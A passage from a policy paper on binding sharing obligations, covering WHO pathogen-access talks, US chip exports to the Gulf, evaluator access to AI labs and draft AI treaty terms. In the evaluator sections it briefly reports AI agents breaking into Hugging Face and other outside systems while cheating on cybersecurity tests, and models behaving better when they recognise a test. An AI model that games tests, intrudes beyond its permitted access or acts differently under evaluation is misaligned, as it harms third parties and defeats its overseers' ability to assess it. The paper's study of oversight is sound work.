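The member states missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. Their September round ended without consensus, though delegates told Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, that positions were converging. On 13 November they reaffirmed their aim of finishing by the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that the Brazilian co-chair spoke of significant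 progress on access and benefits, and that three more rounds are due in January, February and March.

### Enforceable contracts and anonymous access

The main dispute is over what a company must promise before it receives a pathogen sample or its genetic sequence. The African states and the Group for Equity, whose 33 members include Brazil, China, India and Indonesia, disagree with an EU-led group that includes Britain, Japan and Canada.

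The African states propose a "federated" system in which countries keep control of their samples and raw data, and manufacturers sign binding contracts with WHO before they get access. In December 2025, more than 80 developing countries submitted draft standard contracts. They also want manufacturers to pay subscriptions, transfer technology and license pandemic products, according to *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Cullinan, 2026). The EU prefers a "hybrid" system that would connect existing laboratories and databases and offer several routes to access.

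Buder (2026) points out in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that both proposals include binding contracts. The decision to extend the talks also expressly calls for legally binding contracts with WHO. Reports that the EU opposes such contracts therefore oversimplify its position. The two sides disagree over whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms on which WHO would later negotiate with each manufacturer, and over how early in research a company's duties should begin.

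Developing countries want to know in advance what they will receive. At the September talks, Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, argued that sharing should not depend on improvised negotiations during a pandemic. Pakistan rejected voluntary contributions or goodwill as a substitute for contracts. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that Indonesia's delegate answered the charge that this approach was too "transactional" by saying there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

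The EU and other industrialised countries worry that applying the full set of duties to every user from the earliest stage of research could slow vaccine development, burden small companies and lead researchers to get their samples and data elsewhere. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called the transactional approach "very unsuited to get to good results" and complained that ideology was holding up the whole agreement.

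The influenza framework gives each side some support. When WHO negotiated with vaccine makers one by one, eight of the first nine donated less than the standard 10%, which favours fixing the terms in advance. WHO's bargaining position is also weak, because it is one of many customers for a product that few companies make. But half of the 18 vaccine makers that used WHO's laboratory network had not signed at all, which supports the EU's concern that companies will avoid a demanding system if they can.

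Anonymous access to pathogen samples and genetic sequences would make it much easier for companies to avoid a duty to supply vaccines. Developed countries have pressed for rapid sharing, which under some proposals would let users remain anonymous, Hindustan Times reports. Developing countries want users to register. A company may need only the sequence to design a vaccine. In January 2020, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, before it had a sample. If a company can download a sequence without giving its name, WHO may not know whom to ask for doses.

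Both proposals would attach a permanent identifier to each sample and to any sequence derived from it, so that others could trace its origin and who had shared it. Buder notes that the identifier would create no legal duty by itself. It would work much better if users also had to register, since an identifier doesn't show who has used the data without disclosing it. But registration can delay scientists who need the data at once to identify a new virus. A sensible compromise might let anyone use the data for research after a simple registration, with the duty to share doses beginning when a company develops a product for sale.

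Developing countries' case for early contracts is stronger because they have to deliver first. A country cannot take back a pathogen's genetic sequence once it has published it, and the vaccine it hopes to get in return may be a year away. Britain had the same problem when it shared its wartime atomic research. A government that would trade an AI model's weights for later computing time should agree the terms for that time before it hands over the weights.

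A better contract with the manufacturer would not prevent another stoppage like India's. Serum had a contract in March 2021, and its doses stayed in India. WHO's influenza contracts would excuse a company in the same situation. Article 12 requires the annex to help vaccine exports, but this requirement is much vaguer than a promise by each government to let WHO's share leave the country. Such a promise would at least give other states a claim against a government that blocked a shipment. That government would, however, be under the most pressure to break its promise when its own hospitals were full.

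## Chip deliveries and model access in current AI arrangements

AI chips are now subject to the same kind of government control that India used to keep vaccine doses at home in 2021. The United States has let companies in the Gulf buy tens of thousands of advanced chips, but it is not known to have taken on a duty to deliver any. Its export licences allow sales without requiring them. Outsiders who want to test an AI model mostly rely on voluntary pledges by the company that owns it. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which legally requires companies to give regulators access and lets regulators fine those that refuse.

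### Chips announced, approved and delivered

In May 2025, during President Donald Trump's tour of the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia announced plans to buy large numbers of American chips, mostly from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. According to press reports, the UAE could buy up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company. Humain, a new company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, planned to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Its five-year plan would require several hundred thousand, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*.

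Later in 2025, the US government authorised the UAE and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 chips each, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The Emirati approval went to G42 and covered only about a third of the company's reported share of chips for a single year.

The chips took longer still to arrive. The UAE's ambassador announced the first Nvidia shipments in May 2026, according to The National's *Despite Iran conflict, AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East* (2026). Washington had approved the shipments only after the UAE gave assurances that unauthorised parties would not get access to the chips. In Saudi Arabia, Humain's cloud service was running on Nvidia systems by the end of August. Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* that it was also using chips from Nvidia's rival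 AMD. None of these accounts gives the number of chips delivered, so outsiders cannot tell how many of either country's 35,000 have arrived. In October, Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more, which also need US approval.

Approvals have since grown. On 23 November 2026, the United States approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar. Up to 200,000 will go to data centres that American companies own there, and the rest to Qatar's state-owned AI company.

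In return, the UAE pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion that May and later spoke of almost $1 trillion. These are political pledges that cover far more than AI, and neither state is known to have accepted a penalty for missing them. The UAE's pledge averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of its annual output, so the UAE may well fall short.

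According to press reports from October 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held back chip approvals to press the UAE to finalise its investments. He risked little by doing so because the United States had not yet released the chips.

### A permission with an expiry date

US law bans the export of the most advanced AI chips to many destinations without a government licence, which permits sales to particular buyers on stated conditions. Even with a licence, Nvidia does not have to sell, and the government can refuse, suspend or revoke a licence. Buyers have little scope to challenge these decisions in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of them from ordinary judicial review.

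Licensing policy also changes quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration dropped it in May, two days before exporters had to comply. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its policy even for China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. In July 2026 it gave the UAE much better treatment by moving it to Country Group A:5, which includes close American allies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

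The July rule is still a permission, though a broad one. A note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, explains that the rule widens the exceptions to licensing without abolishing it, and that BIS must approve recipients by name. Emirati government agencies can now receive advanced chips without a licence, but most state-owned companies can't, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies operating in the UAE can also receive them without a licence.

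G42 and Core42 lose this status automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The rule also refers to the two becoming American companies, for which Skadden quotes a deadline of 10 April. Nobody outside the government seems to know what this condition requires. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never encountered such a clause. G42 might only have to register in an American state, or might have to sell a majority of its shares to an American owner. The political economist June Park, quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the company.

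Saudi Arabia's access is less secure because Humain holds a licence that the United States can revoke for a specific product or user. Park warns that the licence "may be ephemeral".

Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported for Reuters that BIS attributed the UAE's better treatment to its help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and to its investments in the United States. A quarrel over Iran or a shortfall in investment could therefore lead the United States to withhold chips. American domestic politics could also threaten the UAE's access. An Abu Dhabi investment firm bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, and before the November 2026 midterm elections Democratic lawmakers said that if they won control of Congress, they would investigate whether this had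 influenced the chip approvals.

If BIS let G42's status lapse, G42 would be in much the same position as COVAX when India stopped exports. It would have a willing supplier but no claim against the government that stopped the shipment.

### Who depends on whom once the chips are abroad

The United States has no practical way to retrieve chips from a hostile host. It can still forbid their resale to third countries, block replacements and refuse to approve sales of the next generation. Refusing approval is probably the strongest threat, because a data centre that cannot buy new chips falls further behind with each generation. EnterpriseAM notes that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same US approvals, so the Gulf states cannot avoid US controls by switching to another American supplier.

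The host country controls the land, the electricity and the police, so American companies that put chips in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh depend on it to keep the power on and the building open. These companies will own or use many of the chips. OpenAI is building a large data centre in the UAE with Oracle and other partners. In the Saudi company Humain's latest plan with Nvidia, 50 of the 84 megawatts will serve an unnamed American customer. If the chips are spread evenly, that customer will use about 16,000 of the 27,000 chips. A count of chips shipped to a country therefore overstates the computing power its government gets.

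Gulf investors also hold assets in the United States. Core42 is expanding a data centre site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If relations broke down, each side could freeze or seize the other's assets. These assets work somewhat like an exchange of economic hostages, although nobody appears to have set them up for that purpose and no agreement determines when either side may take them. Chips also make poor hostages because a host that seizes them can use them, as Patell and Guest's proposal showed.

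A third state can destroy a data centre that both parties to an agreement depend on. Strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE, and in September the company said it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck another Amazon data centre, in Bahrain, because the centre helped American military intelligence. A state that owed computing time from a data centre hit in this way might be able to plead impossibility.

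A recipient of computing time in another country also faces the risk that whoever controls the building can see what runs inside it. Estonia dealt with this by keeping copies of its core government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. EnterpriseAM reports that the UAE is interested in a similar "digital embassy". But Luxembourg and Estonia are close allies in the EU and NATO, and a rival would be less willing to host computers it is not allowed to inspect.

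### Whether the exports strengthen or drain American capacity

Supporters argue that the exports extend American computing power. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, describes the Gulf as part of America's global network of data centres, able to serve regions that those in the United States cannot. The Gulf has cheap energy and available land, and its funds pay much of the cost. Soliman also regards the United States and China as the main competitors to supply the region, so if Washington refused, buyers might turn to Chinese companies.

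Opponents argue that the exports give away scarce chips. Before 2025, the US government blocked most large chip exports to the Gulf because it feared the chips would reach China. G42 has since sold its interests in the Chinese technology company Huawei, but Park notes that other Emirati state funds still invest in China. Some American legislators also worry about supply at home. In 2025 the Senate backed a rule that would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill. Nvidia argued that its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of chips.

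Much of this disagreement depends on what limits American AI companies at the time. If factories cannot make enough chips, each chip sent to Riyadh is one fewer for a data centre in Texas. If the Texas data centre has to wait two years for a power connection, the same chip would sit in a warehouse, and exporting it would not reduce American computing power in the meantime. The limit can change from year to year, which makes a long-term duty to deliver a fixed number of chips awkward. For now the United States avoids the problem by issuing permissions, which let it approve exports when chips are plentiful and refuse them when they are scarce.

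Who controls the chips matters as well as where they are. Chips that an American company uses in Qatar add to American capacity as long as Qatar keeps the building running, while the 100,000 chips meant for Qatar's state company add to Qatar's. That is almost three times what G42 or Humain could buy under the 2025 approvals, and it is probably the better measure of how much relative capability the United States is giving up.

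### Access for governments and outside evaluators

Chip exports depend on government permission, but access to models mostly depends on the consent of the companies that built them. The table compares the main current arrangements.

| | Legal status | Access | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American government institutes | Voluntary | Models before and after release | No legal penalty; bad publicity and the loss of government expertise |
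| Anthropic's arrangement with METR | Voluntary pledge | Internal systems, roughly as staff have | Public criticism |
| OpenAI's pilots with four organisations | Voluntary, on signed terms | Selected models, records and staff for limited periods | Public criticism; perhaps a contract claim |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors or evaluators | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act | Binding duty | The model, through an interface or other technical means, including source code | A fine, and possibly restrictions on sale |

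The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test AI models by agreement with developers. At a British summit in November 2023, leading companies backed government testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that several had still not allowed it. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US body access to major new models before and after release. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had also given both bodies versions of its models without safeguards.

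Companies have some reason to cooperate, because governments know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a company may not, and the tests are a small burden. But a government that finds a serious danger could ask for a delay. A company that expected such a request would have the most reason to stop cooperating, and the agreements would not prevent it from doing so.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

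In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during similar tests. In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access".

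Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with other leading AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish. By the measure Downs and colleagues use for treaties, a promise to hire an auditor is shallow for a company that already works with several.

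Anthropic began an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrower task than METR and needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for its evaluations and also has a commercial partnership with it, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no such business ties.

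On 5 November, METR published the results of an earlier, separate assessment of Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

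These findings were unwelcome to Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace and which was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic let METR publish them anyway, which counts in favour of voluntary access. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. His second reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI development could increase the risk METR was studying. A government evaluator that could read the evidence without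 publishing it would avoid that problem, though it might then pass the details to its own country's companies.

OpenAI announced its first evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether the company's models try to undermine efforts to control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The research organisation Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

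Apollo's terms of access to OpenAI are narrower than those of most employees. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

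Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI connected it to the White House accord and did not mention the September promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* includes a quotation making the same connection. Mowshowitz's criticism seems right, since few employees need permission to talk to a colleague. OpenAI replaced a demanding promise with one it could keep more easily in only two months, and the main consequence was some bad publicity.

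One of Apollo's terms would be useful in a treaty. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell the public about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Companies could more easily hide a refusal in an earlier METR project. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing before it approved the release of its information. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were not solidly defensible or particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Because a company could withdraw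 unnoticed, a report in which every company cooperates is weak evidence that companies generally do.

### The European Union's power to demand access

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission legal power to evaluate a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, so access does not depend on good relations with the provider. The Commission can use this power when other information is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

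Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses access to its model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could owe up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost a large company far more than a fine. Providers can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice.

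The power is strongest for a model that a company sells in Europe. A company that wants to keep its secrets could stop offering the model there, much as industrial states avoided the duty to share seabed technology by staying out of the convention. The Act may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Such models can still do harm, as when agents running inside OpenAI's own tests attacked Hugging Face. The voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI cover internal models, so they may reveal more than the binding European duty does, but only for as long as the companies agree to continue.

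A fine does not itself give the Commission access to the model. A company that values a secret at €5 billion would rationally pay €600 million to keep it if it faced no worse penalty, so the threat to remove its model from the European market is important. An American company might also ask its government to retaliate, which would turn a dispute about model access into a trade dispute between states.

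### Formal access that reveals little

A provider can give evaluators real access and still leave them unable to learn much, most simply by providing only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Models may also recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would.

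Limits on the number of tests can be just as damaging. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. An evaluator who can run 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999^1,000) of seeing it happen even once. With 30,000 tasks, the chance is about 95%. If a provider uses the model for millions of tasks a day, the dangerous behavior would occur hundreds of times daily, but an evaluator allowed only a small number of tests would probably report no problem.

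A provider can also leave a model's safeguards on during testing. If the model then refuses to help design a weapon, the evaluator learns that the safeguards worked on that request, but not whether the model could help if someone got around them. Access to versions without safeguards is therefore valuable to government testers.

Giving evaluators too much material can hinder them as much as giving them too little if they lack time to read it. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site to study the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave them more records than they could properly review in that time. According to Mother Jones, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

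A treaty on evaluation access would need to specify which versions of a model evaluators can test, how many tests they can run, whether safeguards are off, and how long they have. Even then, evaluators may not know which models the company has. An evaluator who can inspect records of what runs on the company's chips is more likely to discover an undisclosed model than one who can only log in to the model the company chose.

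### Who has received model weights

The reported terms for embedded evaluators mostly describe work inside the companies. METR will test saved versions of OpenAI's model by sending them tasks, which doesn't require keeping a copy. An evaluator can therefore learn a great deal about a model while the company keeps the weights.

The clearest known case of a leading American company giving model weights to a government is domestic. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers at three American nuclear weapons laboratories to share. Running the model there requires having the weights on the laboratory's machine. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement who could copy them or whether it could later take them back. It gave them voluntarily to its own government, a customer rather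 than a competitor, so the case is weak evidence of what a state would hand to a rival.

Governments can also download the weights of models that companies publish, such as Meta's Llama models. A company that publishes weights takes on no duty to any particular state and can keep its next model secret.

### What would test these arrangements

No party to the chip or evaluation arrangements described here is publicly known to have faced a choice as severe as India's in March 2021. There is no known case of a Gulf state losing promised chips because American companies suddenly needed them, or of a company opening its best model to evaluators when doing so meant losing its lead.

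G42's April 2027 deadline is the nearest fixed-date test of American reliability. If BIS extends the company's status, that will be weak evidence of reliability, because the United States would give up little by continuing to supply a friendly investor. An extension during a severe chip shortage would be much stronger evidence. If BIS refuses, G42 will keep its existing chips but lose easy access to new ones, and the UAE will have to decide whether to slow its investments in response.

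Evaluators would face their hardest case if they found that a company should not release a model it expects to earn billions from, while a competitor was about to release a similar one. The company could then end its voluntary programme. METR, Apollo and Transluce could tell the public that it had done so, but they could not finish their tests.

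## Proposed treaty terms for sharing compute, weights and access

The chip exports and evaluation programmes of 2026 depend mostly on permission and goodwill. Researchers have proposed agreements that would create obligations instead, but most of these would forbid states from doing something, such as training very large models. Few would require a state to hand anything over, and the proposed penalties are mostly for breaching other obligations.

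### What states would share

Dennis and colleagues sort the options for sharing by stage of production. States or companies could share the inputs to AI, such as compute, data, skilled people and training methods. They could share access to finished systems through an application, an interface that lets other software query the model, or published weights. They could also share the money earned from AI. One example Dennis and colleagues give is a pool of computing time that several states pay for together, much as European states built the CERN particle physics laboratory.

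Dennis and colleagues survey options without imposing obligations, but they do consider what happens if a provider stops supplying AI. A country that has planned its public services around promised AI may be more vulnerable than if it had never received the promise, and a provider could extract concessions by threatening to withdraw. They conclude that sharing will probably need mechanisms for commitment and accountability, but leave the design of those mechanisms to later negotiations.

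They also point out that markets may spread some benefits without a treaty. At the early 2025 prices they used, moderate use of a leading model through its interface cost about $18 a month, or roughly 9% of monthly economic output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, though prices were falling quickly.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) comes closer to a duty to deliver. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep dangerous systems and the chips they depend on away from non-members. The states that gain most from AI would have to contribute to programmes that spread the benefits, especially to members in the Global South. Recipients could choose subsidised access to models, help with adapting them, computing capacity reserved for running them, training or cash. O'Keefe sets no quantities and wants recipients to lead in defining them, so until they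 do, a rich member could meet the duty by contributing very little.

A member that breaks the rules of Chips for Peace risks expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and software. But O'Keefe worries more about recipients than providers, because a recipient could collect chips and weights, then leave the agreement and keep both.

Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, has proposed transferring model weights to licensed entities in member states. A licence lets the issuing authority decide who may hold a copy and how they must guard it, but revoking the licence doesn't erase the copy. A licence alone also doesn't help a recipient whose provider never sends the next model.

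### A draft treaty that mostly restrains

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a complete draft treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and fear that AI much smarter than humans would cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would supervise a technical body responsible for inspections.

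The table sorts the draft's main terms. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the proposed limit.

| Subject | What the draft provides | Type of term |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Parties prohibit it | Restraint |
| Training above 10²² operations | The party gives the technical body supervised access to code and data, and copies of the model on request | Duty to deliver |
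| Existing AI models | Parties may keep running them on monitored chips | Permission |
| Chip sales between parties | The technical body normally approves them | Permission |
| Violations | The Executive Council may require the violator to give up AI hardware | Duty to deliver, as a penalty |
| Withdrawal | The departing state moves its larger chip clusters abroad, under control the Council approves, or permanently disables them | Duty to deliver or destroy |

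These terms allow a state without its own AI industry to keep using today's systems and to buy chips from anyone willing to sell, but they don't entitle it to either. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could attract members by offering access to AI infrastructure, but the draft doesn't specify how much any state must supply.

The duty to open training runs to inspection is the best enforced in the draft, because the technical body can refuse to let a run begin if it gets too little access to the data. The body has less leverage once training is over, when the owner already has a finished model and still owes a copy of it.

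Owners would also want the draft to be clearer about who can receive those copies. One article bars parties from gaining access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but another requires the technical body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The drafters presumably meant models to be an exception to that duty, but an American company would want the exception written into the treaty before it delivered weights to a body that reports to China.

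The draft's penalties include closer monitoring, sanctions, the loss of chips and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities where someone is trying to build superintelligence. The Executive Council acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself or veto a short-notice inspection of its own sites. A party may use force without the Council's prior approval, but only to prevent dangerous AI development. A state that never received promised computing time could not use these powers to obtain it.

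A state must make its largest handover when it leaves the treaty. It must give 12 months' notice and, within that time, remove or disable every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that leaves because it thinks its survival is at stake is unlikely to give up its chips first. Letting it disable them instead helps a little, since it would not be giving its rivals computing power.

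### Delivering in stages, or early

Small reciprocal steps limit what either side can lose, as they did in the uranium purchase. The party that owes computing time could supply it for a month, after which the recipient would admit inspectors or ship minerals for a month. Each could stop if the other did. Scher and colleagues propose stages for transparency and restraint. In their example, the United States and China begin with joint declarations and later exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, leaving out weights and algorithms. Staging compute deliveries is an inference from that example and the bargaining models.

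Either side can still defect when a step becomes large enough to matter. Stages also give a dishonest party time to cheat. Scher and colleagues consider registering the largest data centres within 10 days and smaller ones over the following weeks, but they warn that this phased approach would give states more chances to hide chips. An obligor could likewise hide its best chips during the early months of a delivery schedule.

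Weights are difficult to deliver in parts, but an obligor could hand over each model a year after first using it. The obligor would lose little of its lead each time, and the obligee would still receive something useful. However, the obligor could stop deliveries before the model that mattered most, and the obligee would then have cooperated for years in return for only outdated models.

Another approach is to agree on sharing before anyone knows who will lead. Dennis and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise a share of any profits above a very high threshold while their profits are still far below it. Such a promise is easy to make because the company may never owe anything, but it can become very hard to keep later. OpenAI began with a rule that capped investors' returns and directed any excess to a nonprofit. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that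 by early 2025 it was planning to abandon that model to attract investors.

It is harder for a state to take back assets it has already handed over than to break an early promise to share them. Dennis and colleagues also describe a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. If states set it up now, recipients would own an asset that gained value as the companies did. The companies' home government could still tax the dividends heavily or block their transfer, but it would have to interfere openly with property that others already held.

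Early delivery works less well for compute and weights. Chips delivered today will be obsolete within a few years, and nobody can deliver a model that does not exist yet. Early delivery also shifts the temptation to break the deal from the supplier to the recipient. A recipient that promised to follow safety rules in return for chips can keep the chips and stop following the rules, as O'Keefe fears.

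### A deposit behind twelve deliveries

A party that owes compute can also place a deposit in escrow, which it loses if it stops delivering. Patell and Guest proposed escrow to secure an American promise of restraint, and this term extends their idea to deliveries of compute.

Suppose a state, the obligor, owes the obligee 5 million chip-hours a month for a year, which takes about 6,850 chips running continuously. A chip-hour rents for $2, so each delivery costs the obligor $10 million in compute that it could have used or rented out. The obligee has already done everything it promised, and the obligor expects to gain nothing from later cooperation. A neutral bank holds the obligor's deposit and returns it after the twelfth delivery, or pays it all to the obligee as soon as the obligor misses one.

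By defaulting before the first delivery, the obligor would save everything it owes, which is 12 × $10 million = $120 million. A deposit of $120 million would therefore remove the gain from defaulting. If the deposit were only $60 million, the obligor would do better to default at once. The bank could return $10 million after each delivery, because the remaining debt falls by the same amount.

If the value of compute triples to $6 an hour and stays there, each remaining delivery will cost the obligor $30 million. The deposit is denominated in dollars, so it won't rise with the value of compute.

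| Deliveries left when the price triples | Value of the compute still owed | Deposit, if the bank holds it to the end | Deposit, if the bank returns it monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $360 million | $120 million | $120 million |
| 8 | $240 million | $120 million | $80 million |
| 4 | $120 million | $120 million | $40 million |
| 1 | $30 million | $120 million | $10 million |

With eight deliveries left, the obligor gains $120 million by defaulting if the bank still has the whole deposit, and $160 million if the bank has been returning it monthly. Holding the deposit to the end protects only the last four deliveries.

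A brief shortage gives the obligor less reason to default. If it knows that the high price will last for two of those eight months, the compute it still owes is worth 2 × $30 million + 6 × $10 million = $120 million, and the full deposit is just enough to deter default. A third month of high prices raises the total to $140 million, and defaulting becomes profitable again.

Payment on delivery reduces the deposit needed in normal times but makes the arrangement more fragile. If the obligee pays $8 million for each delivery, the obligor saves only $2 million by withholding one, so a deposit of $24 million is enough. If the price triples, the obligor saves $22 million on each delivery, or $264 million over the year, which is eleven times the deposit.

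The obligor could still default if the deposit were indexed to the price of compute. If the price tripled with eight deliveries left, the bank would ask for another $120 million. The obligor could refuse to pay for the same reason that it would refuse to deliver. It would lose the $120 million already in the bank but keep compute worth $240 million.

Indexing the deposit to the price of compute works only if the money already deposited covers any price rise before the next payment is due. Futures exchanges collect deposits daily, so prices seldom move far between payments. For compute worth $120 million, the obligor could start with $144 million and adjust the amount weekly if the price never rose by more than 20% in a week. If the price could triple overnight, perhaps because a government banned chip exports, the obligor would have to deposit $360 million at the start.

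The parties would also need a price, outside either side's control, for chips of the same speed with the same connections. That price could be misleading in a shortage, because cloud companies may put customers on waiting lists instead of charging more. A government that believes one more training run will decide a race may also value the chips far above any market price.

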